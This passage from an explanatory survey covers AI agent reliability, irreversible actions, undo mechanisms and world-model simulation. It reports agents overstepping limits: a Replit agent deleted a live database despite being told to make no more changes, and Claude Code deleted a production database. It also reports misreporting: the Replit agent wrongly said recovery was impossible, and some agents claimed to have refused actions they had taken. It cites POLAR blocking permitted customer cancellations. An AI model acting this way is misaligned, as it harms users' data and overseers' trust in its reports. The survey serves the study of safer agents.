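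The failure rate among runs still going can fall over time even if agents don't get safer as they proceed. For example, an agent might face two equally common kinds of task, with a half-life of 1 hour on one and 16 hours on the other, and a constant hazard within every task. Overall, 27% of runs would fail in the first hour, but fewer than 5% of the surviving runs would fail in the ninth, because nearly all of them would be on easy tasks. More generally, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the horizon curves in use can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

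Zhao learns more by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If every task had a constant hazard, two successes on a one-hour task would be as likely as one success on a two-hour task. In METR's current data, for the typical leading model, two successes on a one-hour task were about as likely as one on a 1.4-hour task. Runs of the same task therefore have the same outcome more often than they would under a constant hazard. Under Zhao's assumptions, this means that the risk of failure rises more than in proportion to a task's length. Mistakes might compound within a task, or longer tasks might be harder per minute, and METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations. The result holds for all five leading models in METR's older data, but in the newer data it disappears when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people were actually timed on.

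Ord's formula is still a useful rough guide near the 50% horizon. Its estimate of a seven-minute 99% horizon for an agent with an eight-hour 50% horizon is much less reliable, and the true value could be shorter or longer by a large factor.

### Horizons in late 2026

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), presents new evaluations of public models. Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at about 13 hours and the 99% horizon at about 35 minutes. The table of measured horizons suggests that both figures are too high.

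Horizons this long are hard to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that its earlier set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The new set has longer tasks, but according to Faisal, most of the human completion times are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

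METR's main tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The companies' own data look quite different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform in the company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours, a small fraction of a working week.

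The gap may be even wider at an 80% success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inside OpenAI and Google with estimates that extend METR's chart to the same models using a general index of AI capability. According to Faisal, Naam's internal 80% horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

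Those ratios probably overstate how unreliable the agents are, because some real requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If at least a fifth of requests at every length were like that, even a perfect agent could complete no more than 80% of them. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. Still, real work includes both clear and unclear requests, so the internal figures are probably the better guide to how a single live attempt will go.

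### What happens when the agent repeats a task

An agent's successes can be spread unevenly across tasks. In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that were about as long as its 50% horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a calculation by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

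Reliability therefore falls more slowly with repetition than simple multiplication suggests. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length, or horizon, at which four runs in a row succeed half the time. This horizon was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one run. It would have been four times shorter if the hazard were constant and the same for every task. An agent with an eight-hour horizon for one run could expect to succeed four times in a row about half the time on tasks of about 3 hours 20 minutes.

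Results in customer service are similar. When Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench in 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a retail task (pass^8) was below 25%. Newer models vary widely in consistency on the business tasks of Li, Ko and colleagues. As a share of the model's single-attempt success rate, pass^20 was 21% for Qwen3.8-27B and 71% for Claude Opus 5.

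An agent that succeeds 97% of the time will complete twenty runs without a failure more often than not, so a perfect record over twenty runs is weak evidence that an agent is more reliable than that. To show with 95% confidence that an agent is at least 99% reliable on one task, a tester needs about 300 consecutive successes. Testers can feasibly run that many trials in a sandbox, but not where each failure does permanent damage.

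*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency over repeated runs as only one part of reliability. It separately measures robustness (how well performance holds up when conditions change) and predictability (how well one can tell in advance when the agent will fail). It finds that recent gains in capability have improved reliability only slightly. Predictability may be the most valuable of the three for irreversible actions, because an agent that fails a third of its tasks is much less dangerous if it can tell which ones it will fail and stop to ask.

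### Voting before acting

So far the agent has carried out the first action it proposed at every step. It could instead compare several candidate actions before performing one, as GTA1 does on the desktop. This comparison needs no reset.

Take the agent with a 1% error rate again and have the model answer each step three times independently. The agent does whatever at least two of the answers agree on. The majority is wrong only if two or three answers are wrong, which happens with probability

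3e²(1 − e) + e³

If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three answers is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Voting on every step raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps from one in 23,000 to 74%, but takes three times as much computation. An agent that can repair everything except 20 irreversible steps can vote only on those 20, which raises its success rate from 82% to 99.4% and takes 40 extra answers.

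*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took this idea much further. Its system, MAKER, splits a task into single steps and samples answers to each until one answer is k votes ahead of the others. If there are only two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The k that a task needs grows only logarithmically with its number of steps. At a 1% error rate, k = 2 gives a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps, and k = 4 gives a 99% chance of completing a million, with about four samples per step. Even at a 10% error rate, k = 8 would give a 98% chance of completing a million steps, with about ten samples per step.

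The experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made all of them without an error. This disproves the strong form of the compounding-error argument, which says that a system built on an unreliable model must fail on a long enough task. The underlying model still made errors on some steps, but the system around it removed them before they took effect.

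However, the puzzle suits the method unusually well. A short rule gives the right move in every position, and the position of the disks contains everything a player needs to know. Each step can therefore go to a fresh copy of the model with no record of the previous half-million moves. Few jobs can be divided this way. METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. Nobody can list the steps of such a task in advance.

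Voting also depends on errors being independent. Suppose the same 1% error rate includes one step in 1,000 on which the model is wrong every time, perhaps because the instructions are misleading. Three votes then complete 1,000 steps only 29% of the time instead of 74%. Adding more votes can't raise this above 37%, because the extra samples repeat the same mistake. Over a million steps, the chance of success would be almost zero. The high agreement between repeated runs in METR's data shows that agents often fail the same tasks repeatedly, which suggests that their errors may not be independent.

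Different models might make different mistakes, and they could discuss their answers before voting. However, *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, cautions that messages in a debate can be persuasive and confidently wrong. An error can then spread from one model to the others.

Many steps are also hard to decide by voting. Two samples of a chess move are either the same or different, but ten drafts of an email to an angry customer will all differ, so the agent needs a judge to choose among them. The judge may choose the wrong draft, just as the judge in the desktop experiments sometimes failed to choose a successful run. Other steps depend on facts that no sample contains. If a "Continue" button immediately charges the customer's card without any notice on the page, ten samples may all include pressing it.

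## How many real actions are irreversible, and how many can be made undoable?

An agent that repairs its ordinary mistakes can still fail on irreversible steps, so its chance of finishing a job depends on how many it faces. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions in a large sample were irreversible. That figure depends on what counts as irreversible, and engineers can lower it by building ways to undo actions.

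### Degrees of reversibility

Suppose an agent charges a customer's card twice by mistake. If the shop notices before any money moves, it can cancel the second charge. After that, it can only send a refund, which returns the charge but not any overdraft fee it caused. If the agent instead sent the money to a fraudster who has already withdrawn it, the shop may get nothing back. So a payment can be undoable, compensable or neither, depending on how much time has passed and who received the money.

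Many banking actions are only partially reversible. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades a draft memo as fully reversible, a blocked card or a trade within its cancellation window as partially reversible, and a released wire transfer as irreversible. Reporting suspicious activity to a regulator is irreversible and also has legal effect.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A log of every change may meet only the first condition.

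Restoring even a complete backup can do damage if other people have kept working. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy also erased the later edit. A merge program kept the later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped.

Engineers can do least about the condition about outsiders, because restoring a backup doesn't erase what people have learned. Once a customer has read an email meant for someone else, deleting it from the server removes only one copy, and a correction only adds a second message. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives two examples from software: reverting a local file doesn't retract a release, and cancelling a tool call doesn't remove data that the call has already copied.

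A company can make some leaks harmless afterwards, for instance by changing an exposed password, although an intruder may have used the password before then. It can't do the same for a leaked medical record.

A mistake also can't be fully undone once someone has noticed it. If an administrator of a live system sees an agent trying to open a forbidden folder, restoring every file from backup won't make the administrator forget it, and they may tighten permissions before the agent's next attempt. A reset can erase that memory only in a sandbox, where the administrator is simulated.

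### The measured share

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls from their context, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of emailing a customer.

If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a job of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one, and a job of 1,000 calls would contain about eight. An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong but repairs every reversible mistake would then finish the 1,000-call job 92% of the time. But irreversible calls are surely concentrated in certain kinds of job, since an agent that answers customers' emails may do something irreversible in every job.

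The sample is also limited to one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, which mostly happens in files that are easy to restore. The share of irreversible actions is probably higher in customer service or finance. Sampling by call gives extra weight to long jobs with many repeated file edits. Claude couldn't distinguish real calls from tests, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying data by hand.

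A count of tools gives a very different number. Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 tools that agents can connect to, using five classes from R0 (read-only) to R4 (the hardest to undo). They put 62.1% in R0 and 21.5% in R4, which is more than half of the tools that can change something. Both results can be true because an agent may read a hundred files for every message it sends, and because Waghmare and Sufi grade each tool by the broadest effect it can have.

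Their grades are drafts, and they show how uncertain such judgements are. Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count the chance that an outsider sees the change. Anthropic's 0.8% also depends on a model's judgement, and a stricter reading of "irreversible" could raise it considerably.

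Irreversible actions can cause most of the harm even if they are rare. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, reversible ones outnumber them 124 to 1. If an agent is equally likely to get any action wrong, irreversible mistakes cause half the total harm when they are, on average, 124 times as harmful as reversible ones. If a reversible mistake costs $1 of someone's time and an irreversible one costs $1,000, irreversible mistakes cause 89% of the harm.

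The 0.8% figure is a poor estimate of how many actions are dangerous. Some irreversible actions are minor, such as sending a meeting reminder, and Waghmare and Sufi point out that a compensable action can hurt people before the compensation arrives.

### Three cases of lost data

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose service builds programs from users' descriptions and hosts them. He had told the agent to make no more changes. By his account, it deleted the app's live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

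The same month, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI lost files that Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying it out, had asked it to move into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, and the agent moved the files without checking that the folder existed. In Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file to the folder's name, so each file apparently overwrote the one before. The agent concluded that it had lost the data, and this time that seems to have been correct.

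In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to remove duplicate cloud resources. According to his published account, the agent decided that the cleanest way was to have Terraform, a program that manages such resources from a stored list, delete everything on that list. But the agent had loaded an old list that described the live site, so the command deleted the site's database, with two and a half years of coursework, and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the data about a day later.

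The Replit agent underestimated the chance of recovering the data. Claude Code misidentified what it was deleting, which is worse because a warning about irreversible actions doesn't help when the agent takes the data for duplicates. Both owners recovered their data from copies the agents had not destroyed. Three cases that became public can't show how often agents lose data or how often people recover it.

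They do suggest that users shouldn't rely on an agent's account of what they can recover. An owner who is wrongly told that data is gone may give up on recovering it, or overwrite it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a rollback window that lists the completed steps the system can restore and marks the effects it cannot automatically compensate for.

### How engineers build undo

An early design for language-model agents came from Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the proposed action beforehand. Their system lets the agent act and gives the user a way to reverse the result. It does this in two ways:

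- **Reverse operations.** The model writes an undo command to go with each action. For files and databases, the system can first test the pair on a small copy. Other users can keep working in the meantime, but the undo command may be wrong.
- **Versions.** The system keeps the earlier state. In a database, it holds the change open until the user commits it, and for files it uses Git, a program that records successive versions. This gives firmer guarantees but costs more time and storage.

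When an action can't be undone, as with sent email, Patil and colleagues try to limit the damage instead. A user might let the agent read email but not send it. An engineer can also change the action itself, for example by having the system save a local copy of an email before deleting it.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, applied undo to agents that repair faults in cloud services. The system works in short transactions:

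1. It records the current state and a severity score, which combines the number of alerts, breaches of service agreements and lost capacity.
2. The agent carries out a repair plan of up to 20 commands, and the system puts each change on a stack.
3. If the severity score is no higher than before, the system keeps the changes.
4. Otherwise, it works back through the stack, undoes the changes in reverse order, and lets the agent try another plan.

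The system refuses any action that can't be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For instance, instead of deleting a file, it moves the file to a backup volume. Chen and colleagues tested how much undo contributed on 13 simulated faults, with GPT-4o as the model.

| Version | Faults repaired, of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Retry from wherever the last attempt ended | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
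| Undo, then retry | 9 | 812 seconds |

The test covered only thirteen problems, but the gap between three and nine is large. Retries alone hardly helped, because a failed repair usually left the service in a worse state for the next attempt. With undo, the agent could use generate-and-test on a running system.

The guarantee covers only the state after each transaction, so a service can still get worse during one. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 15 to 30 before the system returns it to 15. Customers might well notice an outage in between, and undo won't restore the lost time. The design also assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that every undo is exact. Chen and colleagues concede that exact undo remains difficult where the service interacts with outside systems.

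Many tasks involve several systems, each with its own way of undoing changes. An agent might edit files, add rows to a database and call a web service in a single task. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes attaching one identifier to everything a task touches. To cancel the task, the software would restore a snapshot in each system that keeps versions and run a compensating action in each system that doesn't. Cancelling one agent's task must also leave other agents' work intact, which the paper treats as an open problem.

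*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that modify their own harness, including its prompts, tools and settings. If an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the new settings no longer contain the 30, so the undo procedure works only if it recorded the old value beforehand. A model made one attempt at each of 600 tasks, and the researchers checked whether its undo procedure worked from many different starting states. In 122 tasks the change wasn't good enough. Of the 478 useful changes, 281 passed the undo check and 197, about two in five, failed it.

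Most of those 197 changes could be undone with a fuller set of commands. The language for writing undo procedures had none for some of the things the agents changed, such as files and network connections. Using that language, a program with privileged information about each task could undo only 48 of the changes. After the researchers added the missing commands, it could undo 191, and they attribute the other six failures to the program's own shortcuts. This is encouraging for software whose state engineers can record, but a richer undo language would not make it possible to take back a sent email.

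### The cost of refusing or asking

An agent can also avoid irreversible actions by refusing to take them. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave each action a reversibility score between 0 and 1, based on hand-written rules about which tools can undo which others. An action with an exact inverse scores near 1, one that can only be compensated for scores lower because a fee or other effect remains, and an irreversible one scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The system blocked anything below 0.80.

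Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on three kinds of simulated customer service. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and service. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks, possibly because the system blocked many of their mistakes. The stronger models often did worse. The reward of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. Some customers want to cancel an order, and an agent can't help them if it is blocked from doing so. Task reward doesn't measure how much harm the blocking prevented, so blocking might still be worthwhile where mistakes are very harmful.

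Asking a person for approval avoids the refusals but takes up that person's time. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs, their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, slightly more than the 1,895 times under a crude rule of asking before any action that changes something. Sorting actions into finer classes didn't reduce the number of approvals needed, partly because the system also treats some web requests as possible leaks.

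### Learning reversibility from the order of events

Hand-written rules don't cover an unfamiliar environment. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, showed how an agent can estimate reversibility from experience. They define the degree of reversibility of action a in state s as

φ(s, a) = the highest probability, over all ways of behaving, of returning to s after taking a

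An action is reversible if the agent can, with probability 1, return to the state it was in before. Computing that probability directly is generally hard, so one method estimates reversibility from the order of events instead. A whole vase always comes before a broken one, whereas an open door comes before a closed door about as often as after it. The method takes pairs of observations from recorded runs, shuffles each pair, and trains a neural network to predict which came first. Nobody has to label the data, because the recordings already contain the right order.

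The action's score is the estimated chance that the old state comes after the new one in runs that contain both. A score near 0.5 suggests that the agent moves freely between them, and a score near 0 suggests a one-way change. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the agent's chance of returning, if it keeps behaving as it does now, is at most twice the score, so a score of 0.05 means at most a 10% chance.

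Showing that no other behaviour would undo the action is much harder. If the agent takes every available action at least 10% of the time, an undo that takes three steps guarantees a score of only 0.0005, so the score would have to be below that to rule one out. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, one push that looks final takes at least 17 moves to reverse, and no realistic amount of data could rule out an undo that long.

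The method still worked well in small environments. In one, an agent had to reach a goal without trampling grass. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained the order predictor on random runs and then blocked every action that scored below 0.2. The agent learned to reach the goal and damaged no grass, even during training. In Sokoban, a penalty for irreversible moves helped an agent learn faster and consistently solve a set of 1,000 levels.

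However, the random runs had to include trampling grass for the predictor to learn its effects. This is fine in a simulator, but a company can't repeatedly delete its customer database to train a predictor. It could use records of other people's accidents instead. The predictor can also mistake a habit for an irreversible sequence, such as when an agent always checks its email before its calendar. And because the predictor uses only the agent's observations, it can classify sending an email as reversible if the inbox looks the same afterward.

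Language models start with an advantage because they have read about deleted databases and wire transfers, but they don't always use that knowledge before they act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents recognise when they should not act, either from the instructions alone or from what they discover during a task. Some agents committed an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Recognising when not to act is a broader skill than predicting what someone could recover afterwards, and an agent could fail at either.

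Models can also miss details of the tools. During the review of Waghmare and Sufi's grades, the AI system rated a web page search tool as read-only because it had overlooked an option that makes the tool write its results to a file.

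## Can an agent test its actions in a simulated world first?

An agent can't take back an email, but it can predict how a customer will react before sending it. In this internal form of generate-and-test, the agent produces several candidate actions, tries each in a world model and performs only the one with the best predicted result. Failed attempts use some computing time but change nothing in the real world. How well this works depends on how accurate the world model is and how the agent uses its predictions.

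According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a world model only has to capture the properties of the environment that matter for its purpose. If an agent is shopping for a kettle, its world model has to include the price and whether a click will place an order, but it can leave out the colour of the page header.

### WebDreamer

The web agent WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, uses a language model as its world model. The idea is that a model trained on a huge number of web pages can often predict what a click will do. On a shop's home page, WebDreamer would look for the cheapest red kettle like this:

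1. GPT-4o proposes several actions, such as opening the kitchen department or typing "red kettle" into the search box, and then drops the irrelevant ones.
2. A language model writes a short description of how each remaining action would change the page.
3. GPT-4o scores each predicted result from 0 to 1, as the 2024 tree search did with real pages. WebDreamer averages the scores over several predictions and judgements.
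4. The agent performs the action with the highest score on the real page.
5. It looks at the page that actually appears and starts again, until it declares the task finished, runs out of steps or keeps repeating itself.

WebDreamer can also look further ahead by imagining another action on the predicted page and predicting its result. It still performs only the first action before planning again. Engineers call this method model predictive control and have long used it to run machinery.

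These GPT-4o results are dated, but the comparison between the methods is still useful. The last two benchmarks use live websites, where the researchers couldn't run tree search because it relied on resetting the site.

| Benchmark | Acting directly | WebDreamer | Real tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, 233 tasks | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web, 100 tasks | 26.0% | 37.0% | – |
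| Mind2Web-Live, 104 tasks | 20.2% | 25.0% | – |

On VisualWebArena, simulation achieved about 70% of the gain from real search without any resets. WebDreamer solved 14 more tasks than the agent that acted directly and six fewer than tree search, though a gap of six tasks could easily be chance. It was also much faster than tree search, taking about three minutes on a shopping task compared with 13. With no planning, the task took a minute and a half.

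To check whether the gain came merely from comparing several options, Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had GPT-4o score the proposed actions directly. This helped a little, but much less than the full method. The difference is slightly odd, since the same model wrote the predictions in the full method and had no extra information about the website. Writing out the consequences apparently made it use knowledge that it otherwise didn't.

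These results provide little evidence about safety, however. WebDreamer has no special rule for irreversible actions, so it treats "Place order" like any other button. It also performs the best-scoring action even if all the scores are poor.

### Why looking one step ahead worked best

WebDreamer did best when it predicted only the immediate result of each action. When it predicted two or three steps ahead, it still beat acting directly, but by less. Gu and colleagues traced most of the decline to imagined actions that the predicted page didn't offer. For example, the model might predict that the kitchen department will open and then imagine clicking on a cheap red kettle that the prediction doesn't mention. As a result, imagined runs that start with a bad action score nearly as high as those that start with a good one.

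Ordinary prediction errors accumulate as well. Suppose each simulated step goes wrong with probability at most ε, and run the simulation alongside reality with the same actions. The two agree until the first wrong prediction, so after H steps they still agree with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. The simulated chance of success therefore differs from the real one by at most

1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε

With a 5% error per step, the simulated chance of success could be off by 5 percentage points after one step, 40 after ten and 92 after fifty. If the agent collects a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, the error in the total can reach εH(H + 1)/2, where ε is the error per step and H is the number of steps, so it grows with the square of H. Reinforcement learning researchers call results of this kind the simulation lemma.

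The compounding-error formula also applies to simulated steps, but without the corrections a real agent can make when it sees that it has landed on the wrong page. If a simulation predicts the wrong page, its later predictions build on that error. WebDreamer limits the problem by observing the real page after every action, which discards the accumulated error.

An agent that simulates only one step ahead can't see problems that arise later. For example, buying a non-refundable flight looks like progress if the simulation ends with the purchase, but a step or two later the agent finds that every hotel is full on those dates.

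The bound describes the worst case, and many errors don't affect the agent's decision. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) therefore proposes training a world model to predict pages that lead the agent to the same decision as the real page would, instead of rewarding it for matching the real page's text. A predicted page can match the real one almost word for word and still leave out the only product the agent was looking for.

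### Giving the simulator better information

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly language models lose accuracy as world models. The researchers showed three models the current screen and an action, and asked which of two screens would come next. The models were right 77–86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then asked the models for complete procedures for 40 tasks, and an AI judge found that only 50–65% of the procedures agreed with the software's tutorials. When the models could consult relevant tutorials, the figure rose to 85–95%, which suggests that they mostly lacked facts about the particular software.

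The R-WoM system looks up tutorials before it simulates. It also ranks the simulated outcomes, because scoring each one separately often fails to distinguish between plausible ones. On 87 desktop tasks from OSWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 28.5% of the time when it acted directly, 31.2% with WebDreamer's method and 38.5% with R-WoM. Tutorials without simulation didn't help (27.8%), so the two seem to work better together. R-WoM did best with about three simulated steps.

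For OSWorld tasks without published tutorials, Mei and colleagues generated tutorials from recordings of other tasks. R-WoM helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet less on these tasks, raising its success rate by about 3.5 points over acting directly. Two newer models gained the same amount, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, went from 45.8% to 49.3%. WebDreamer's method, which simulates without tutorials, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by only half a point and lowered the scores of the other two models by 1.4 points each.

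A developer can also train a model specifically to predict what an action will do. In *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two small open models learned from tens of thousands of recorded runs in text environments. The better one predicted the next state exactly 99.9% of the time in simulated household tasks, 98.6% in science tasks and 79.1% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model that had seen only three examples, scored 77%, 73% and 57%.

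Li and colleagues then had agents complete whole tasks inside the trained world model and replayed the same actions in the real environment. In household tasks, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents that had worked in the real environment from the start. The figure was 91% in science tasks but only 67% in the shop. Product searches caused much of the shortfall in the shop, since a world model can't predict what a shop has in stock. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's relative success rate in the shop rose from 56% to nearly 100%. An agent should therefore use the real environment for lookups that change nothing, and simulate only the actions that would change something.

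The training data limits what a world model can predict. The recorded runs came from GPT-4o, and the simulations were less reliable for a weaker agent that behaved differently. In a smaller experiment with science tasks, the weak agent's ratio was 0.49 when the world model was trained on GPT-4o's runs alone, and 0.81 when it was trained on runs from several agents. Runs by competent agents contain few of the mistakes whose effects a cautious agent most needs to predict.

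Gu and colleagues trained Dreamer-7B, a small world model that did nearly as well as GPT-4o in WebDreamer, on data from software that clicked, typed and hovered more or less at random on live web pages. They kept 3.1 million of the results after removing failed and potentially harmful ones. Random clicking opens many menus and search pages, but it presumably completes few purchases without an account or a payment card.

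### Checking a purchase before making it

WebShop allows a direct test of whether simulation prevents irreversible mistakes, because a task ends as soon as the agent checks out. *From Word to World* had agents simulate the checkout first. The agent bought the product if the world model predicted success and kept shopping otherwise. The table shows success rates for four of the seven agents, by the maximum number of these checks.

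| Agent | No check | 2 checks | 4 checks | 10 checks | 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

All seven agents did better with the check, but the gains for the two strongest were small enough that chance could explain part of them. At best, the check prevented about one in ten of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures.

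More checks didn't always help, and GPT-5 lost nearly all its gain when it could make fifty. Li and colleagues think that repeated checks fill the agent's transcript with unusual material and change how it behaves. Another, simpler reason may be that an agent with fifty chances to pass an imperfect check can eventually pass it with the wrong product.

### How search finds the simulator's mistakes

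An agent that simulates many actions and takes the one with the highest predicted value tends to favour actions that the simulator overrates. Suppose the agent can take one safe action, which gains $10, or any of several harmful actions, each of which loses $100. The simulator predicts the safe action's value correctly. It has a 98% chance of classifying each harmful action as harmful, independently of the others, and otherwise predicts a gain of $20.

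| Harmful candidates | Chance of choosing one | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | +$7.80 |
| 10 | 18% | −$10 |
| 50 | 64% | −$60 |
| 100 | 87% | −$85 |

The simulator is equally accurate in every row. A longer list gives it more chances to overrate an action, and the agent picks the overrated action because it looks best. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. A coding agent in a sandbox has some protection, since a patch that only looked good will usually fail the tests. An agent that simulates an irreversible action has no later test, because trying the action for real means taking it.

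The effect is weaker for an agent like WebDreamer, which compares a handful of actions, few of them harmful, than for a tree search inside a simulator, which can compare hundreds of sequences. If a second simulator's errors were independent of the first one's, both would miss the same harmful action only 0.04% of the time, and the 64% in the table would fall to 2%. But two language models trained on similar web pages may lack the same fact, for the same reason that their votes may share the same mistake. Averaging several predictions from one model, as WebDreamer does, removes random errors but leaves the shared ones.

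Some simulators are also consistently too optimistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text world models, describes a study that compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people. Many of the simulated users were too polite and forgiving. An agent that tests ten replies to an angry customer on such a simulator may find that the simulated customer accepts all ten. The survey also cites evidence that language models often fail to predict hidden side effects that spread through a company's systems. For instance, deleting a customer record could stop an invoice in another department, but the simulation would show only the deleted record.

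### Games and robots

Learned world models have advanced furthest in games. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented in 2025, learned to predict Minecraft from recordings of people playing. Its agent practised only inside the learned model, then obtained diamonds in the real game, a task that takes many thousands of actions.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, does something similar for robots. It learned mostly from internet video, plus about 62 hours of robot recordings. It then controlled robot arms that picked up and moved objects in two laboratories where the researchers hadn't collected any training data. The system predicted the results of possible movements and chose those that would bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal.

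These systems show that an agent can do much of its trial and error outside the environment where it will act. But they had many recordings to learn from, and their mistakes had minor consequences, since a Minecraft player who dies comes back to life and a robot that misses a cup can reach for it again.

A language model can also write a simulator as an ordinary computer program, which people can read and test. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this for four Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a maze full of ladders and deadly drops, the program predicted the player's exact position after the chosen action 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an earlier method. An agent that used these predictions reached five of eight subgoals. But whenever the player died or got stuck, the software returned the real game to the last subgoal reached. So the simulator reduced the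 number of real failures, but the agent still relied on resets to recover from the rest.

Programs of this kind suit environments with fixed rules. Where the rules are open-ended, as in most dealings with people, Li and colleagues recommend in their survey using a language model as the simulator, even though its predictions are harder to verify.

### What a capable agent must know

Someone might argue that a highly capable agent must already have an accurate world model, because it could hardly succeed at long tasks without one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem much like this. It assumes an environment with these features:

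- There are finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions, and their effects don't change over time.
- From every state, some sequence of actions leads to every other state.

The agent receives goals made of up to n subgoals in sequence, including choices of the form "do this or do that". On every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then estimate P with an error of at most

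√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, an observer gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a button sometimes fails. One goal is to press it 100 times and see at most 30 failures, and the other is to press it 100 times and see more than 30. Each goal requires a different first move. A competent agent pursues the likelier goal, so its first move reveals whether it acts as if the button fails more or less than about 30% of the time. The observer repeats this with other thresholds, and the one where the agent switches goals gives an estimate of the failure rate. Goals with more presses give a finer estimate.

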